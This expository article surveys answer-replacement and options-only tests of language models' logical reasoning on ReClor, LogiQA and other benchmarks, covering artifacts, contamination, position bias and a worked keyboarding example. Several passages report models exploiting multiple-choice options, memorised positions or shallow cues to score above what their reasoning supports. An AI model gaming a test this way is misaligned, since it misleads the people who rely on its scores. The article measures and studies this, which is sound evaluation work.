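# Answer-replacement tests of logical reasoning in language models

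## What is an answer-replacement test, and what is it meant to find out?

An answer-replacement test checks how a language model arrives at its answers to multiple-choice questions. Researchers first record the model's accuracy on a set of questions. They then replace the text of every correct option with a statement such as "none of the other options is correct", leave the rest of each question unchanged, and run the model again. The difference between the two accuracies is the replacement drop. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% has a replacement drop of 20 percentage points, or a relative drop of 25%, because it lost a quarter of its original accuracy.

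Researchers run this test because a multiple-choice score records only which letter a model chose. A correct answer earns the same mark whether the model worked through the passage, picked the option that looked most like a typical right answer, or had seen the question and its answer in its training data.

In *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Bao, Gendron and colleagues (2023) extended the test to logical reasoning questions. On one dataset, the accuracy of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, fell from 87% to 15%. Newer models have shown much smaller drops. In *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of replacement in 6,235 exam questions, and none of the twelve models they tested lost as much as 2.5 percentage points.

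### The parts of a question

A logical reasoning question starts with a context, a short passage of facts or argument. It then asks something about the passage, such as what must be true if the passage is true or what would most weaken the argument, and lists several options, usually four. The key is the option that the benchmark scores as correct. The others are distractors, which exam writers generally try to make plausible. Random guessing among four options gives an accuracy of 25% on average, which is called the chance level.

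Liu, Weng and colleagues define strictly deductive questions exactly. Each question has a context C, a set of options o and the index a of the key, which is the correct option. The context must entail the key (C ⊨ o_a), meaning that the key cannot be false if everything in the context is true. The context must not entail any other option (C ⊭ o_j for every j ≠ a). A distractor can therefore be true, as long as the context doesn't guarantee it.

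Most answer-replacement work on logical reasoning uses the ReClor and LogiQA datasets. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes them as the most widely used in the field and says that developers have tested and even trained models on them.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) gathered 6,138 questions for *ReClor* from open websites and books. Just over 91% came from real GMAT and LSAT exams, the American admission tests for business and law schools, and the rest came from practice exams. Each original question had five options. To stay within fair use of copyrighted material, Yu and colleagues shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random.

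LogiQA's questions come from China's National Civil Servants Examination. To build the dataset, Liu, Cui and colleagues (*LogiQA*, 2020) started with 13,918 questions and removed duplicates, questions that depended on images or tables, and questions without exactly four options. Five professional English speakers translated the remaining 8,678, and three proofreaders checked them. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later version has 15,937 entries.

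The entailment definition fits LogiQA better than ReClor. LogiQA's test questions fall under five kinds of deductive reasoning, while only 4.6% of the questions in ReClor's test set are about what follows from a set of premises. Many of the others call for the option that most strengthens an argument, most weakens it or best explains an odd result, so "correct" there means something closer to "best of the options given".

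### A worked example

Bao and colleagues print a ReClor question of the strict kind. Its context consists of two statements, shortened here: people with no keyboarding skills cannot use a computer, and people who cannot use a computer cannot write their essays on a word processor. The task is to choose the option that must be true if both statements are.

- A. Anyone who cannot write essays on a word processor has no keyboarding skills.
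- B. Anyone who can write essays on a word processor has at least some keyboarding skills.
- C. Anyone who cannot write essays on a word processor cannot use a computer.
- D. Anyone with some keyboarding skills can write essays on a word processor.

The key is B. To derive it, let K stand for having keyboarding skills, U for being able to use a computer and W for being able to write essays on a word processor. With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the context is:

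¬K → ¬U
¬U → ¬W

Contraposition is the rule that "if P then Q" is equivalent to "if not Q then not P". It turns the first line into U → K and the second into W → U. Chaining the two gives W → K, which is option B. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2021) use the same question in *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text* to illustrate a program that extracts such formulas from a passage and extends them by contraposition and chaining.

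As for the distractors, the context leaves only four kinds of person possible, and each option can be checked against all four.

| Keyboarding skills (K) | Can use a computer (U) | Can write essays on a word processor (W) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | true | true | true | true |
| yes | no | no | false | true | true | false |
| yes | yes | no | false | true | false | false |
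| yes | yes | yes | true | true | true | true |

Option B holds in every row. The other three options all fail in the third row, where the person can type and use a computer but never learned the word processor. Options A and C reverse the implications given in the context, ¬K → ¬W and ¬U → ¬W. Option D treats keyboarding skills as sufficient for writing essays on a word processor, but under the context they are only necessary.

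The table's columns for A and D are identical because the two options are contrapositives of each other. Only one option can be correct, so a test-taker who notices the equivalence can rule out both without reading the context, a shortcut the exam's writers may not have intended.

The test then replaces the text of B with "none of the other options is correct". The two statements in the context stay the same, so the same four kinds of person are possible and the columns for A, C and D do not change. None of those three options follows from the context, so B, with its new text, is still the correct answer.

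The logic is unchanged, but the solver's task is slightly different. In the original question, it was enough to derive W → K and find it in the list. In the new one, W → K is no longer listed, so the solver has to reach the answer by ruling out A, C and D. A single counterexample rules out all three here, but other questions need a separate argument against each distractor.

### The argument behind the test

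Bao and colleagues wanted to catch models that return answers which merely look correct. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, give a fuller rationale, for exams in school and university subjects. The new key has no connection in wording or in concept with the question, they argue, so recall cannot lead a model to it, and the model has to discard every other option. Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

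1. After the replacement, the none option is correct and the distractors are still wrong.
2. A model that found the original key by reasoning from the context will reject the distractors and choose the none option.
3. A model that found the original key by recognising it has lost what it recognised, and will often choose a distractor.
4. So a fall in accuracy points to recognition behind part of the original score.

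The test depends mostly on the claim that a reasoning model keeps its score when answers are replaced. If that claim is true, then by another contraposition, a model whose score drops was not reasoning on some questions. Concluding that a model reasons because its score stayed steady would be the same mistake as option A.

Each premise can be doubted. If a question asks for the best option, removing that option may leave a runner-up that is defensible, so the "none" option is not clearly correct. Sánchez Salido and colleagues removed questions that did not suit the replacement, including 53 of the 1,003 in their private set of Spanish university-entrance questions.

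It is also unclear whether a model that reasons would pick the none option. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early experiment with "none of the above", notes that in ordinary multiple choice a model only has to weigh concrete options against each other, while a none option requires it to judge each one independently. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes the hypothesis in its title. A model that did this could use the context to rank the options sensibly and still choose the least bad distractor.

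Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that none options are common in exams but are usually wrong, so a model relying on past association would avoid them and might score below chance. They consider this a strength of the test, because it makes the new correct answer hard to reach by association. But a learned reluctance to choose none options could also lower the score of a model that had understood the passage.

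Finally, a model that had memorised the old key might still answer correctly without logical reasoning, by detecting that the key was missing and choosing the none option.

### Artifacts, contamination and remembered positions

"Recognition" in this argument can mean three things. One is the use of artifacts, features of the options that happen to correlate with being correct. Yu and colleagues looked for them in ReClor's training questions and found that correct options were about 6% longer on average than wrong ones. Some words also correlated with correctness. For example, 65% of the 23 occurrences of "motive" were in correct options, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The length difference is slight and the words are rare, so neither would help a model much alone. But a model that had learned enough of these patterns could beat chance on a question it had not seen before, sometimes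 without seeing the context.

Contamination means that the test questions or their answers are in the training data. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, flags a question as contaminated if a web search finds it with its answer in exact or nearly exact form. Pages that contain only the relevant knowledge don't count, which is sensible because models are supposed to learn facts from the web during training. ReClor's questions came from open websites and books, so it is almost inevitably exposed to contamination.

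A model can also memorize the position of the correct answer. In the extreme case described in *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (2025), a model that has learned to associate the correct answer with position A is always right when the answer is there, and guesses with 25% accuracy when it is anywhere else.

In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) report an experiment suggesting that contamination can cause a model to remember the positions of answer options. They took 600 questions that a model had got wrong, trained it further on 300 of them, and then tried to tell the two halves apart. One method checked whether the model could reproduce the wording of the options, and another checked whether it gave the highest probability to the options in their original order. Both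 worked fairly well. On the F1 scale, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100, the wording method scored between 82 and 100 across eight set-ups and the order method between 78 and 96. Training on a question can thus cause a model to memorise both its wording and the order of its options, and a test that changes one may not affect the model's memory of the other.

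Shuffling the options changes only their order. Suppose the correct answer to the keyboarding question moves from B to D. A model that has memorised "the answer is B" now gets it wrong, but one that has memorised the sentence about essays and keyboarding skills finds it under D and gets it right. So does a model that relies on length or telltale words, because these move with the text. Bao and colleagues therefore built a shuffled set to look for memorised positions and a separate replaced set to look for answers that only seem right. For ReClor, Yu and colleagues had already shuffled the exam's options, so a model that had memorised the letters from an LSAT book would often have the wrong ones, and could have learned the right ones only from the dataset itself.

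The effect of shuffling the answer options varies greatly between models. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), shuffling lowered the average score of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, from 77.3% to 38.5% on three medical benchmarks. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) shuffled the options in 1,037 LSAT questions, and GPT-5's score went from 98.8% to 98.7%. This is good evidence that GPT-5 wasn't relying on the answer letters, but it doesn't show whether the model remembered the wording. To test for that, Ku compared scores on those older questions with scores on an LSAT from April 2025, after the training data of every model in the study ended. None of the six large models scored more than 2.5 points higher on the older questions, which gives little sign of memorisation.

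A drop in score after the answer options are shuffled may come from a model's preference for certain positions rather than from memory. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna did 1.1% to 1.5% better with the original order on a task with images, but does not establish whether the model had seen that order before or the order happened to suit its strong position bias.

Shuffling the options cannot affect some models' answers. Several models in Bao and colleagues' experiments score each option separately, using only the context, the question and that option. The input doesn't include the order of the options, so a steady result after shuffling comes from the input format and doesn't show whether the model reasons.

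Replacement, by contrast, removes the key's wording, along with any artifacts in that wording and any memory of the sentence, but leaves the key under the same letter. A model that had memorised "B" for the keyboarding question would get the replaced version right without reading it. Bao and colleagues also built a third set, in which they both replaced the key and shuffled the options. They meant it to test more complex reasoning, but it would also expose a model that had memorised the letter whenever the shuffle moved the key to a different one.

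## Can a model find the right answer from the options alone, and is that a shortcut?

An options-only test shows a model the answer options and hides both the context and the question. Most language models score above chance on it, and some get more than half of the questions right. Many researchers treat this as evidence of shortcuts, while others argue that a capable model can infer the question from the options, which takes reasoning.

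*World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) notes that reading exams assume candidates have to read the passage, although computer systems that predate today's models had reached reasonable scores without it by using general knowledge. Human candidates could use the same knowledge to skip the reading.

### ReClor's EASY and HARD questions

Yu and colleagues sorted ReClor's 1,000 test questions using five language models (GPT, GPT-2, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa) trained only on the answer options. They trained each model four times from different random starting points (seeds) and picked out the questions it answered correctly all four times. Random guessing would be right all four times on (1/4)⁴ of the questions, or about 4 in 1,000. Each model was right all four times on 200 to 245 questions.

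Let C(m, s) be the set of test questions that model m got right with seed s. A question is EASY if at least one model always got it right:

EASY = ⋃ₘ [C(m, 1) ∩ C(m, 2) ∩ C(m, 3) ∩ C(m, 4)]
HARD = all test questions − EASY

This put 440 questions in EASY and 560 in HARD. The table shows how RoBERTa-large, a bigger version of one of the five, performed on each set with different inputs. Yu and colleagues used RACE, a larger collection of English reading exams for Chinese school students, for extra training. The last row comes from ten graduate students who answered ten questions each.

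| Test-taker and input | All questions (%) | EASY (%) | HARD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, options only | 43.2 | 69.5 | 22.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, question and options | 45.8 | 72.0 | 25.2 |
| RoBERTa-large, context, question and options | 55.6 | 75.5 | 40.0 |
| The same, after extra training on RACE | 65.1 | 78.9 | 54.3 |
| Graduate students, full input | 63.0 | 57.1 | 67.2 |

Adding the question to the options hardly helped. Many ReClor questions use stock wording that gives little information about the subject, such as "which one of the following, if true, most strengthens the argument?" Also adding the context helped more, raising accuracy by almost 15 points on HARD and 3.5 on EASY.

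Part of the gap between EASY and HARD comes from how Yu and colleagues split the questions. They put the questions that options-only models could answer in EASY, so any similar model will do well there and badly on HARD. This is also why RoBERTa-large could fall below chance on HARD when given only the options. The students' scores are a useful check because they show no sign that EASY questions are easier for people, but the sample was tiny. The percentages are consistent with 24 correct answers out of 42 on EASY and 39 out of 58 on HARD, and Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of students.

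These models had also trained on 4,638 ReClor questions, from which they could learn what a correct option tends to look like. A language model without this training must get its information from somewhere else.

### Memory, single options and guessed questions

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested whether four openly available models (LLaMA-2, Falcon, Mixtral and Phi-2) could pick the right answer without seeing the question. Each model received between 5 and 25 solved examples and then a set of options without a question. The options came from three benchmarks: ARC, which has school science questions; MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; and HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most sensible continuation of a description. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat a majority baseline, which always picks the letter that is most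 often correct. LLaMA-2 reached 58.5% on HellaSwag. People wrote the correct endings in that benchmark and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed some answers.

One possible explanation was that the models had memorised the test. To check, Balepur and colleagues showed them the question but removed anything that distinguished the options. In one version all four options had the text of the correct answer, in another they were blank, and in a third they were left out. A model could then find the right letter only by remembering it. Only one of these runs beat the majority baseline, by a very small margin. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the correct letters. It doesn't test whether they remembered the wording of the correct option, because that wording appeared either under every letter or under none.

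Balepur and colleagues then tested whether the models were reacting to individual options, for instance by avoiding any that contained "not". They had each model judge every option separately as true or false. If the model accepted n options, including the correct answer, it scored 1/n, the chance of picking the correct answer from that group at random. It scored 0 if it rejected the correct answer but accepted another option, and 0.25 if it rejected every option. On ARC and MMLU these scores were lower than ordinary options-only accuracy, so the models gained something by comparing the options. Results on HellaSwag were mixed, and two models did better there when they judged one option at a time.

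The last explanation was that the models guess the missing question. Balepur and colleagues had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as choosing directly from the options. When they swapped in a random question from the benchmark, accuracy was lower in 11 of 12 cases, so the invented questions contained useful information. For LLaMA-2 on ARC, they looked at 43 cases where the invented question was answerable and led to the correct answer. In 42% of these cases, the invented question had the same meaning as the real one.

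However, guessing the question and choosing directly often succeeded on different items. Agreement between the two methods averaged only 0.32 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Balepur and colleagues concluded that guessing the question explains some of the options-only accuracy and that artifacts may explain the rest.

### The case for contamination

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, give more weight to memory. They tested 17 open models on six benchmarks, two of them Chinese. Qwen2-72B scored above 50% on four benchmarks when given only the options. InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag with only the options, compared with 89.2% with the full input. But in subjects such as algebra and logic, where the options are often just numbers or "true" and "false", every model scored close to chance.

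Shuffling the options barely changed the average score on ARC, which went from 38.37% to 38.19%. This rules out a preference for certain positions as the main cause. Cao and colleagues then kept each correct option but replaced the three distractors with wrong options from other questions. Qwen2-72B's score fell from 48.8% to 35.3% on MMLU and from 53.2% to 32.5% on C-Eval, one of the Chinese benchmarks. They reasoned that if the model had simply favoured the correct option, it would have kept choosing it. They suspected that it had memorised particular sets of four options.

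Inference from the options would explain the drop just as well. Suppose the options are oil, coal, trees and aluminium. A model can guess that the question is about renewable resources and choose trees. If the other three options come from unrelated questions, the model no longer has a common subject to guess from. Replacing the distractors therefore disrupts both memory and inference.

Cao and colleagues' training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on the test questions from 15 of 30 MMLU subjects. Options-only accuracy rose from 30.8% to 63.1% in those subjects and from 27.7% to 36.5% in the other 15. With LLaMA-3-8B and a Chinese benchmark, it rose from 33.3% to 62.9% in the subjects used for training and from 32.0% to 34.4% in the others. If training had mainly taught the models general tricks for spotting correct options, both groups of subjects should have improved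 by similar amounts.

So contamination can produce very high options-only scores. The experiment can't show how contaminated the 17 original models were, and the rise of almost nine points in the untouched MMLU subjects suggests that LLaMA-2-7B also learned something transferable. The results don't really contradict Balepur and colleagues' memory test, because that test checked only for remembered letters, not remembered wording.

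Cao and colleagues then use options-only success to detect contamination. They shuffle a question's options four times and flag the question if the model finds the correct answer at least twice. This threshold seems too low. Random guessing would get two or more out of four on about 26% of questions, and a question would also be flagged if the model had inferred it from the options without having seen it before. In their trial, the contaminated questions came from HellaSwag and the clean ones from MMLU, so differences between the benchmarks could also have helped the detector tell them apart.

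### How much do the options add to the question?

An options-only score says what a model can do when it has nothing else. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much the options help a model that also has the question. They ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and economics, and compared these formats:

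| Format | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Options only | Sees the options, reasons about them and chooses one |
| Question with options | Sees both, reasons and chooses |
| Free answer | Sees only the question, reasons and writes its own answer |
| Free answer, then options | Reasons from the question alone, then sees the options and chooses |
| With a none option | Does one of the tasks that involve options, with "No other option is correct" in place of one option |

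With k options, the none option replaced the key in 1/k of the questions and a distractor in the others.

A model will naturally score higher with options than without, because it can guess when it doesn't know. Raman and colleagues allow for this in their measure of exploitation. Let A_MC be accuracy on questions with options and A_FT accuracy on free answers. A model that answered from its own knowledge when it could, and otherwise guessed at random, would score A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k with options. Exploitation, E, is whatever the model scores beyond that:

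E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right with free answers and 90% of the same questions right with four options. Random guessing on the other 40% would raise its score to only 70%. The formula gives E = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20, so neither its free answers nor random guessing can explain 20 correct answers per 100 questions.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered without options, and the gap was even larger for reasoning models. In about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right only with options, there was a harmless explanation: the model worked out a slightly wrong answer and picked the nearest option. Multiple-choice scores were still a good guide to free-answer scores as long as the model reasoned before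 seeing the options.

Reasoning models also scored higher than non-reasoning models when given only the options. The weakest reasoning model beat the strongest non-reasoning model, and Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance. Reasoning models led by an average of 12.6 points, but by only 5.3 when the list included a "none" option, partly because they chose that option more than half the time.

Harder distractors didn't solve the problem. MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU meant to be more difficult, has ten options per question. To compare the two benchmarks, Raman and colleagues rescaled options-only accuracy A to (kA − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the number of options, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1. On this scale, reasoning models gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than non-reasoning models gained from MMLU's. According to a lay summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*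 for ICML 2026, the wrong option a model chooses often gives a misleading picture of the mistake it made.

The exploitation figures need some care because a strong model has little room to show a gap. OpenAI's o3 got 77.3% of the free answers right, so even a perfect score with options would give it an E of only 0.17. Strict grading of the free answers could also make the gap look larger than it is, since they had to match the known answer as a number or formula, with a penalty for too many digits.

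The comparison is also hard to apply to logical reasoning. Raman and colleagues filtered out questions containing phrases such as "which one of the following" or "what can be concluded from the passage", because nobody can answer them properly without the options. Much of ReClor has this form. An argument can be weakened in many ways, so a solver asked what most weakens it has to look at the options to know which answers to compare.

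### Better models find more in the same options

The ReClor split depends on what five models could guess around 2020. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested whether such a filter still works against a stronger model, using 11,990 questions from the official exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, got 38.3% right from the options alone. Ovcharov showed it each set of options eight times in random orders and discarded the questions it got right five times or more. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku scored 20.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on them, also from the options alone.

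Ovcharov also corrected for models' habit of favoring certain answer positions, which can look like knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, apparently above chance, but it chose A on 92% of the questions, and A was correct more often than the other letters. After the correction, four of eighteen models still had a sizeable advantage: GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each of the others scored within about three points of what its position habit alone would produce. RoBERTa's failure to guess the answers to ReClor's HARD questions therefore doesn't show that current models can't guess them.

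Ovcharov's probes found no sign that GPT-5.6 could recall the exam questions, so it doesn't seem to have relied on memory of the exam. The correct options also weren't simply quotations from the law, since a text search through 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation found the right answer to only 12.8% of the questions.

Ovcharov's explanation is that the correct option is more plausible than the distractors. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a distractor has "various everyday transactions". Only the first phrase is a legal term, so someone who knows Ukraine's Civil Code can pick the correct option without reading the question.

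Options-only accuracy depends heavily on how the options are written. In LEXam, another set of law exams, the options are references such as "i and iii" to statements in the question. They mean nothing without those statements, and options-only accuracy was at chance. ReClor's options, by contrast, average 20.6 words, versus 5.3 in RACE and 4.2 in ARC. Most are complete statements, so they give a model far more information even without the question.

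### Is guessing the question a kind of reasoning?

A model that recognises the right legal phrase is using knowledge that the exam is supposed to test. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue more broadly that success with the options alone is not always a flaw, because a model may succeed by recalling facts, rejecting false statements or inferring the question.

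They tested twelve models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark, with and without written reasoning. All twelve models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the model had the question, but in only 15 when it didn't. Letting models reason for longer raised the options-only scores very little.

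To see what the models were doing, Balepur and colleagues read their written reasoning. This is useful only if the reasoning has something to do with how the model reached its answer, so they ran three checks:

1. They compared each model's answers with and without written reasoning. The models kept the same answer far more often than chance would predict, so writing out the reasoning did not greatly change their behaviour.
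2. They gave GPT-5 the reasoning and asked it which option the model had chosen. It was right more than 90% of the time.
3. They took 42 ARC questions that the models had answered correctly from the options and made an obvious change to each. They repeated the correct option, added a synonym for it, replaced it with nonsense or made it factually false. In every case the model either changed its answer or mentioned the oddity.

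In the last check, the reasoning of all three models disclosed their use of planted clues, but the clues were obvious. In one example, "banana" appeared among statements about the purpose of studying organisms. A model's reasoning could mention the banana and still omit a slight preference for longer options, perhaps because that preference affects the answer without going through the reasoning. The second check shows that the reasoning supports the answer, but a justification made up afterwards would support it too. Balepur and colleagues treat the reasoning only as "soft evidence".

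They then sorted 180 pieces of reasoning on ARC by strategy. Some used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false options, noticed what the options had in common or guessed the question. Shallow cues were more common when the model failed. When a model guessed a question and chose the correct option, its question matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, the match rates were 9% and 13%. This large difference doesn't rule out contamination, because a model that half-remembers a question could produce a paraphrase of it.

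Balepur and colleagues also show how a shallow cue can be removed. One question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct answer, the car engine, from the options alone because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

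*BenchMarker* turns the distinction into a rule. Three models see only the options and try to pick the answer and guess the question. A question counts as having a shortcut only if they pick the correct answer but their guess doesn't match the original question. In one example, the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model that picks the can because it is the only drink has used a shortcut, while one that works out that the question is about recycling has more or less answered the original. With GPT-5 judging whether two questions match, the toolkit agreed with human reviewers on 82% of the items they checked.

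*No Question, No Passage, No Problem*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, extends the argument to reading comprehension, where the model is missing the passage as well as the question. Commercial models beat the majority baseline on all five benchmarks. The study then had models either rule out distractors one by one or imagine a passage that would make an option correct. Both procedures gave accuracy close to that of ordinary options-only answers, which the study takes as a sign of genuine reasoning. But similar accuracy is weak evidence of a similar method, because in the 2024 experiments by Balepur and colleagues, two methods with about the same accuracy often got different items right.

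### Reasoning about the exam and reasoning from the context

Even if these models do reason from the options, they may not be doing the reasoning that a logical reasoning question asks for. For example, a reader can answer the ReClor question about keyboarding skills without seeing its context. The correct answer, B, says that anyone who can write essays on a word processor has at least some keyboarding skills, which is roughly true in everyday life. The other options are not, since plenty of people can type and use a computer without having learned a word processor. The reader can also rule out A and D because they are equivalent.

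These are good reasons for choosing B, but they come from general knowledge and from how exams work. Now suppose the context were instead that anyone who can use a computer can write essays on a word processor. By contraposition, this is equivalent to option C, that anyone who cannot write essays on a word processor cannot use a computer. None of the other options follows from it. The four options haven't changed, so a solver who sees only the options has no reason to switch from B to C.

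However clever a solver is, it cannot tell from the options alone whether the context guarantees answer B, because the correct answer depends on both the context and the options. It may still reasonably conclude that the examiner probably marked B as correct.

A model that sees only the options might reconstruct a context and derive the answer from it. This would show that the model can reason from a passage, but only from a passage it had constructed itself. The original and altered contexts fit the same four options, so the model could reason perfectly from the wrong context.

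The objection is weaker for a science test such as ARC. Someone who chooses trees from a list of resources because trees are renewable knows the fact the question tests. Logical reasoning exams deliberately separate what is true from what follows from the context, so answering from knowledge of what is true can bypass the reasoning they test.

For the same reason, BenchMarker's rule would be too lenient for ReClor. A model could guess the exact question, "which one of the following, if true, most strengthens the argument?", without knowing the argument. The rule would also have to compare the context before crediting the model with answering the original question.

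### What "shortcut" can mean

Using the options is not a shortcut when the context is also there. A solver who checks whether the context supports each option is doing what the exam asks, and there is hardly another way to answer a question about what most weakens an argument. Raman and colleagues' measure of exploitation doesn't separate this checking from guessing, because both raise the score once the options are visible.

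For logical reasoning, it makes more sense to define a shortcut as choosing an option that the model would still have chosen if a different context had made another option correct. This definition covers a preference for long options, a memorised answer, and a clever guess about what the examiner had in mind. It excludes elimination, provided the model uses the context to reject the wrong options.

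By this definition, a high options-only score proves that shortcuts are available on a benchmark, but not that a model takes them when it has the full question. When Balepur and colleagues examined reasoning on the same items with the question included, the models no longer tried to guess the question, and most of their shallow remarks came after they had found the answer.

Answer replacement removes the option that a successful guess would pick. When Raman and colleagues included a none option in the options-only test, accuracy on most benchmarks moved close to chance. Replacement can therefore disrupt both crude and sophisticated guessing, and a fall in score doesn't show which kind the model had been using.

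## How is the correct answer replaced, and when is the new question still valid?

What a test can reveal depends on what replaces the correct answer. Most replacement studies of logical reasoning, including those by Bao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, have used an option saying that none of the others is correct. Researchers could also use a false statement that resembles the correct answer, the correct answer in different words, or another statement that follows from the context. Studies that have tried similar replacements mostly used other material, such as arithmetic, chemistry or commonsense questions.

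### Four replacements for the same answer

ReClor's keyboarding question shows how the alternatives differ. In its context, people with no keyboarding skills can't use a computer, and people who can't use a computer can't write essays on a word processor. The correct answer, B, is that anyone who can write such essays has at least some keyboarding skills. Each version below changes only the text of B.

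| Replacement | New text of B | Correct option |
|---|---|---|
| None option | None of the other options is correct. | B |
| Altered key | Anyone who can write essays on a word processor has excellent keyboarding skills. | No option |
| Reworded key | Nobody can write essays on a word processor without at least some keyboarding skills. | B |
| New key | Anyone who can use a computer has at least some keyboarding skills. | B |

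The altered key is wrong because the context guarantees some skill but not excellent skill. The new key follows from the first statement in the context by contraposition.

Of four hypothetical models, one reasons from the context, one has memorised the text of the original correct answer, one has memorised that answer's letter, and one ignores the context and picks the option that sounds most plausible.

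| Replacement | Reasons from the context | Memorised the sentence | Memorised the letter | Picks the most plausible option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None option | right | has to guess | right | usually wrong |
| Altered key | right, if it may reject every option | wrong, if it mistakes the new sentence for the old one | wrong | wrong |
| Reworded key | right | right, if it recognises the paraphrase | right | right |
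| New key | right | has to guess | right | often right |

The exact wording of a none option matters. "None of the above" in position B would literally cover only option A, whereas Bao and colleagues' "none of the other options is correct" covers every other option wherever it is placed. They also added "You can also say there is no correct answer" to the end of each replaced question, so the original and replaced versions differ in more than the correct option. The added sentence is slightly misleading, because the replaced question does have a correct answer, B. A model that writes "there is no correct answer" has understood that the other options are wrong but hasn't given the letter that Bao and colleagues asked for.

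Altering the correct option catches a model that remembers only its letter. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) is a useful guide to writing the altered option, although it uses such options to check whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. In that paper, a language model makes exactly one factual, logical or numerical change to the correct option and keeps the rest of its wording, so that it still looks plausible.

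When no option is correct, the model must be free to reject them all. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models questions on simple addition, general knowledge and medicine, each with two wrong options and no "none of the above" option. The researchers either warned the model that the correct answer might be missing, gave it no hint, or told it to choose one of the two options regardless. A model got credit if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct answer anyway.

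On the addition problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100% when one of the options was correct. When both were wrong, it scored 99% with the warning, 0.1% without a hint and 0% when ordered to choose. GPT-4o also scored 100% when a correct option was present, but never more than 0.9% when it was missing. Both models could do the sums, so these failures reflect how they handle instructions more than their arithmetic. Under the basic prompt, they had to answer "solely with A or B", so a model that picked a wrong option was following instructions. A fair test with an altered key would therefore have to let models reject all the options in both the original and altered versions.

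*Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025) comes closer to testing logical reasoning. Its questions come with a set of facts, and the model may reply "No correct answer" if the facts don't support any option.

Rewording the correct option tests whether a model depends on the answer's exact wording. The change is mild, so a model that has memorized the gist of the answer can still find it. Rewording only the correct option can also create a new artifact if its style then differs from that of the incorrect options. *Bridging AI and Carbon Capture* (2025) paraphrased correct and incorrect options separately in chemistry questions. Paraphrasing the correct options lowered the scores of Llama and Mistral at every level of difficulty. Paraphrasing the incorrect options also lowered their scores but mostly raised Gemma's. A change in score after rewording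 can therefore come from the incorrect options as well as the correct one.

Many paraphrase studies leave the answer options unchanged. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) rewords only the question, and *RobustLR* (2022) rewrites the rules in a deductive problem as logically equivalent ones. In the keyboarding question, "people with no keyboarding skills cannot use a computer" could become "anyone who can use a computer has keyboarding skills". This tests whether a model understands the reworded context, but a model that has memorised the correct option could still recognise it.

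Replacing the key with a new correct statement removes the old sentence without requiring the model to choose a "none" option. A new key is harder to write than a "none" option because it should be about as difficult to derive as the old key. The new key in the table takes one step to derive, while the original took two contrapositions and a chain. An alternative key, "Anyone who can write essays on a word processor can use a computer and has some keyboarding skills", requires both parts of the context but looks more like the original. Both new statements sound reasonable in everyday life, so a model could still choose either one without reading the context.

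*LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026) uses a language model to generate four to six additional correct options for each commonsense question. These options could be used in an answer-replacement test, but the paper combines them into compound answers instead of comparing scores before and after a replacement.

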